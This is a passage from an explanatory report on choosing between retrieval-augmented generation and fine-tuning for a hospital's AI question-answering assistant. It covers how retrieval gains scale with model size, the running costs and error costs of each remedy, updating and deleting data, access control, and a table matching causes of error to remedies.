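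Buskila concludes that a small clinic would do better to adopt a medical model than to build a retrieval system. That advice is reasonable for exam-style reasoning with a model of this size, but it would be dangerous for the belvostat question, because MedGemma cannot have learned a dose that changed after its training.

### How the gain varies with the model

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, measured how the value of retrieval depends on the model. They trained models from scratch, with 30 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then gave each model five passages per question from collections of different sizes. To describe the results, they fitted

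gain = C · (N/10⁹)^−δ · ((D/N)/10)^−ζ · log(1 + η · R/10⁹)

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the collection. C, δ, ζ and η are constants fitted separately for each question set. The gain here is the fall in the perplexity of the right answer.

On seven of the nine question sets, δ and ζ were positive, so smaller and less-trained models gained more. For Natural Questions, δ was 0.604, so a model one-tenth the size would gain about four times as much (10^0.604 ≈ 4.0) at the same number of training tokens per weight.

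The pattern reversed when Singh and colleagues measured accuracy, which is the measure that matters to a hospital. On all six multiple-choice sets for which they could fit the formula, larger and better-trained models gained more. An invented example shows how both results can be true. In a small model, retrieval might raise the probability of the right answer from 0.001 to 0.01 and that of a wrong answer from 0.002 to 0.015. The right answer is now ten times as probable as before, but still less probable than the wrong one. In a larger model, the right answer might rise from 0.30 to 0.45 while the wrong one falls from 0.40 to 0.35. The relative change is much smaller, but the model now answers correctly.

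Enlarging the collection added little after a certain point. A collection with one token for each of the model's weights typically gave 91% of the largest gain. This result applies to general web text, where many pages repeat the same facts. If the hospital's collection lacks the only page on belvostat, adding other text will not supply the missing information.

Retrieval also helped when the collection contained only text from the model's own training data. For the models with at least 728 million weights, the gain was 72% to 92% of the gain from new text. So retrieval also helps a model use facts from its training data that it cannot reliably recall.

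The largest of these models is far smaller than today's leading ones, and all of them used the same simple retriever. They gave so few exactly right answers on Natural Questions and SimpleQA that accuracy hardly varied. The results are better evidence of how measures can conflict than of how much a current model would gain.

### Why the results conflict

The widest differences in RAG's gains come from how much the model already knows about the subject. RAG raised Mistral's score by 39 points on questions about events of 2023 and 38 on those of 2024, but by only about 12 on anatomy. On the medical exam, which covers material that appears many times in the training data of general models, the gain was 1 point or less. A team that tests RAG on public textbook questions will therefore underestimate how much it can help with private protocols.

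The choice also depends on the kind of question. A retrieved passage can supply the date of an event, but a model given six symptoms still has to reason its way to a diagnosis. Training on worked medical cases can improve that kind of reasoning, which may be why MedGemma did better.

Search quality differed just as much. Ovadia and colleagues' questions each came from one passage, and Balaguer and colleagues' search returned the source passage about four times in five. Buskila's collection had no such match between questions and source passages. His result is evidence against one retrieval system, but only a test using passages known to contain the answers could show that better search would not help.

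A model's strength seems to both increase and reduce the benefit of retrieval. Researchers at BMW and two Munich universities tested four models on car manuals and internal vehicle-fault reports (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026, *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*). On the manuals, open models had less prior knowledge than GPT-4o but performed about as well as it did with RAG. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models gained more. Both results make sense if retrieval helps most when a model can process the retrieved text well but lacks the facts. Very small models fail to process the text well, and the strongest models have already learned much of the public material. No single experiment has tested this explanation across the full range of model strengths.

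Finally, supervised fine-tuning teaches the form of an answer as well as its content, as Ding and colleagues' experiment with irrelevant passages suggested. If the test rewards that form, the fine-tuned model's score may overstate how much knowledge it gained from training. A fair comparison would give both systems the same practice with the format, for example by training the RAG reader on questions about facts outside the test.

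### When the two add up

These studies provide little evidence that combining fine-tuning with retrieval works better than retrieval alone. Adding fine-tuning to retrieval usually lowered scores in Ovadia and colleagues' tests, and it raised GPT-4's rate of fully correct answers about farming by one point. On the vehicle-fault reports, Sturm and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference between GPT-4o with RAG and a fine-tuned GPT-4o with RAG.

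In each of these cases, the researchers trained the model without retrieved passages and added retrieval afterwards. The RAFT experiments showed that a model trained to answer without documents can become worse at using them. Combining retrieval and fine-tuning is more promising when each does a different task. *AgriRegion* (2025), for example, describes a farm-advice system in which retrieval supplies the evidence and a fine-tuned Llama 3 writes in the format and tone that farmers and advisers expect.

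The hospital can use Buskila's design to settle the matter. After comparing closed-book, gold-passage and full-system scores, it would test the original and fine-tuned models on the same 400 questions, each with and without retrieval. If the fine-tuned model scores higher without passages but not with them, fine-tuning has mainly taught it facts that retrieval already supplies. If it scores higher in both cases, the hospital should check whether its extra correct answers differ from the original model's answers in substance or only in form.

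### What each remedy costs

Suppose the hospital's assistant answers 100,000 questions a month and retrieval adds 4,000 tokens to each prompt. The model then has to read another 400 million tokens a month, and the cost is

monthly cost of added text = 400 · price per million input tokens

Every dollar in the price per million tokens therefore adds $400 to the monthly bill. Prices change often, so the hospital should use its provider's current list. Sturm and colleagues took the prices below, for GPT-4o and its smaller version, from Microsoft's Azure service in June 2025. They show how the parts of the bill compare, not what the hospital would pay today.

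| Cost | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| RAG: 400 million added input tokens a month | $1,100 | $66 |
| Fine-tuning: one run on 13,936 short questions and answers | $13 | $1.56 |
| Fine-tuning: a month's hosting of the tuned model at $1.70 an hour | $1,241 | $1,241 |

Training costs almost nothing at this scale, but hosting is expensive because the provider has to keep the hospital's own version of the model running day and night. With GPT-4o, the hosting fee equals the cost of the text added by retrieval at about 113,000 questions a month, so the two remedies cost nearly the same here. With the smaller model, fine-tuning would become cheaper only above about 1.9 million questions a month. A hospital that runs models on its own computers pays for the hardware either way, and the comparison depends on how busy the machines are.

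The $13 run trains a model on one set of short answers, and teaching it a whole document collection thoroughly costs much more. At the GPT-4o prices, generating EntiGraph's 455 million tokens of training text would cost about $5,000 and one training pass about $12,500, compared with 13 cents to compute embeddings for the original documents. If the hospital repeated this every month, retraining would cost far more than the added text.

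Retrieval can become expensive too. An agent that reads 56,000 tokens per question, as one did in Du and colleagues' tests, would cost $15,400 a month in input tokens at the same GPT-4o price. Putting the whole drug guide into every prompt would raise the cost similarly.

Staff time may cost more than all of these. After each training run, someone has to test again whether the model has learned the new facts and whether it has forgotten old ones. A pharmacist who takes two minutes to check each of 400 answers will spend more than 13 hours on them. After replacing one page in a search collection, she usually needs to check only a handful of answers.

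Wrong answers also cost money. Sturm and colleagues estimate the expected cost of getting one right answer as

cost = [G + V + H · (1 − R) · (1 − S)] / [1 − R · (1 − S)]

G is the cost of generating an answer, V the cost of checking it, and H the cost of having a person find the answer instead. S is the share of answers that are right, and R is the chance that the user tries again after a wrong one. The researchers set V at $0.10 and H at $1.

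If a nurse never tries again, R = 0 and the formula becomes G + V + H · (1 − S). Each question then costs about $0.58 at the hospital's closed-book accuracy of 52%, and about $0.40, including the added text, with the full retrieval system at 71%. That saves roughly $18,000 a month over 100,000 questions, many times the $1,100 for the tokens. Sturm and colleagues likewise found that RAG was the most expensive method to run but had the lowest total cost.

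Under the formula, an assistant costs more than having a person do all the work whenever G + V is greater than H · S, no matter how often users try again. With these values, that happens when accuracy is below about 10%. In one case, using a model without retrieval cost $1.43 per right answer on the fault reports, compared with $1 for a person.

These estimates assume that the user notices every wrong answer. A nurse who believes a fluent answer that gives the wrong dose will not look it up, and the formula does not include the harm to the patient. The BMW study's accuracy figures may also be too high or too low, because GPT-4o both wrote the questions and judged the answers.

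### Speed, updates and control over the data

Retrieval makes each answer slower because the system has to search and the model has to read more text. The reading usually takes more computation than the search. Singh and colleagues estimated that their model with 3 billion weights used about 14 times as much computation to process five passages as a larger embedding model used to embed the question. *RAGMark* (2026), a framework for measuring RAG systems stage by stage, shows that cutting the retrieved text early also reduces the time and energy spent on writing the answer. A reranker can therefore make up for some of the time it adds if it lets the system send fewer passages to the model.

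A fine-tuned model can answer without a search, and its answers may be shorter. Sturm and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o averaged 26 tokens per answer on the car manuals, compared with 55 for the original model with RAG and 166 for the original without it. Shorter answers arrive sooner, but they may leave out a warning that the reader needs.

Retrieval's clearest advantage is ease of updating. In *RAGPerf*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) treat inserting, revising and deleting documents as routine operations that a search system performs while answering questions. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) gives pesticide registrations, pest alerts and local policy as examples of facts that go out of date in a model's weights. A fine-tuned model needs another training run for every such change.

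Deleting a record from a fine-tuned model is harder still. If a patient's record gets into the search collection by mistake, the hospital can delete it and any stored copies, and later searches will not find it. After fine-tuning, nobody can point to the weights that hold one record, so the dependable method is to retrain the original model without it. LoRA makes this easier, because the hospital can throw away the adapter and keep the original weights.

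A search program can also check what each user is allowed to see before it passes anything to the model, so a porter's question never retrieves the personnel files. A fine-tuned model has no such check, and any fact in its weights may appear in anyone's answer. The hospital could train a separate adapter for each group of staff, but the number grows quickly if access rights overlap. With ten document collections that staff may see in any combination, it would need up to 1,023 adapters.

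Only retrieval gives the nurse a source page to check. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* recommends RAG when the collection is large, changes often or has to provide traceable sources. It describes fine-tuning as more suitable when experts can maintain a fairly stable body of facts and users have poor internet connections. But retrieval can still be possible with a poor connection, since Buskila ran the search and the models on a local computer.

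### From the cause of an error to a remedy

| Cause of the error | How to recognise it | What to try first | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact changed after training | The model gives the old fact closed-book and the new one with the gold passage | Retrieval from a current, dated collection | Remove superseded pages |
| A fact is private or rare | The model guesses or abstains closed-book but answers correctly with the gold passage | Retrieval | Training on many differently worded texts, if a search is impractical |
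| The search misses the passage | The gold passage is absent from the search log | Better splitting, titles in passages, and keyword and embedding search together | Fine-tune the retriever |
| Near misses mislead the model | The gold passage is in the log, but the model answers correctly only when it gets that passage alone | A reranker, fewer passages or a stronger model | Train the reader on the search's own near misses |
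| A document is outdated or false | The answer is grounded but wrong | Correct the collection | Compare important claims with a second source |
| An answer needs many facts | Answers are correct but incomplete | Separate searches for each part | An agent that searches repeatedly |
| The answer fits another place or group of people | A local expert rejects an answer that is right elsewhere | Add the place or group to the question and filter the search by it | Fine-tune on local examples |
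| The model misunderstands the field's terms | It fails even with the gold passage, but succeeds when someone explains the term | Definitions in the prompt | Supervised fine-tuning |
| The model reasons or calculates badly | It has the right figures and reaches the wrong result | A stronger model or a calculator | Training on worked examples |
| The model guesses | It gives wrong answers when the passages lack the answer | A check for sufficient context | Train it to abstain, and watch for needless refusals |
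| The wording or format is unsuitable | Experts accept the facts but have to rewrite the answer | Instructions and a few examples | Supervised fine-tuning, with facts left to retrieval |
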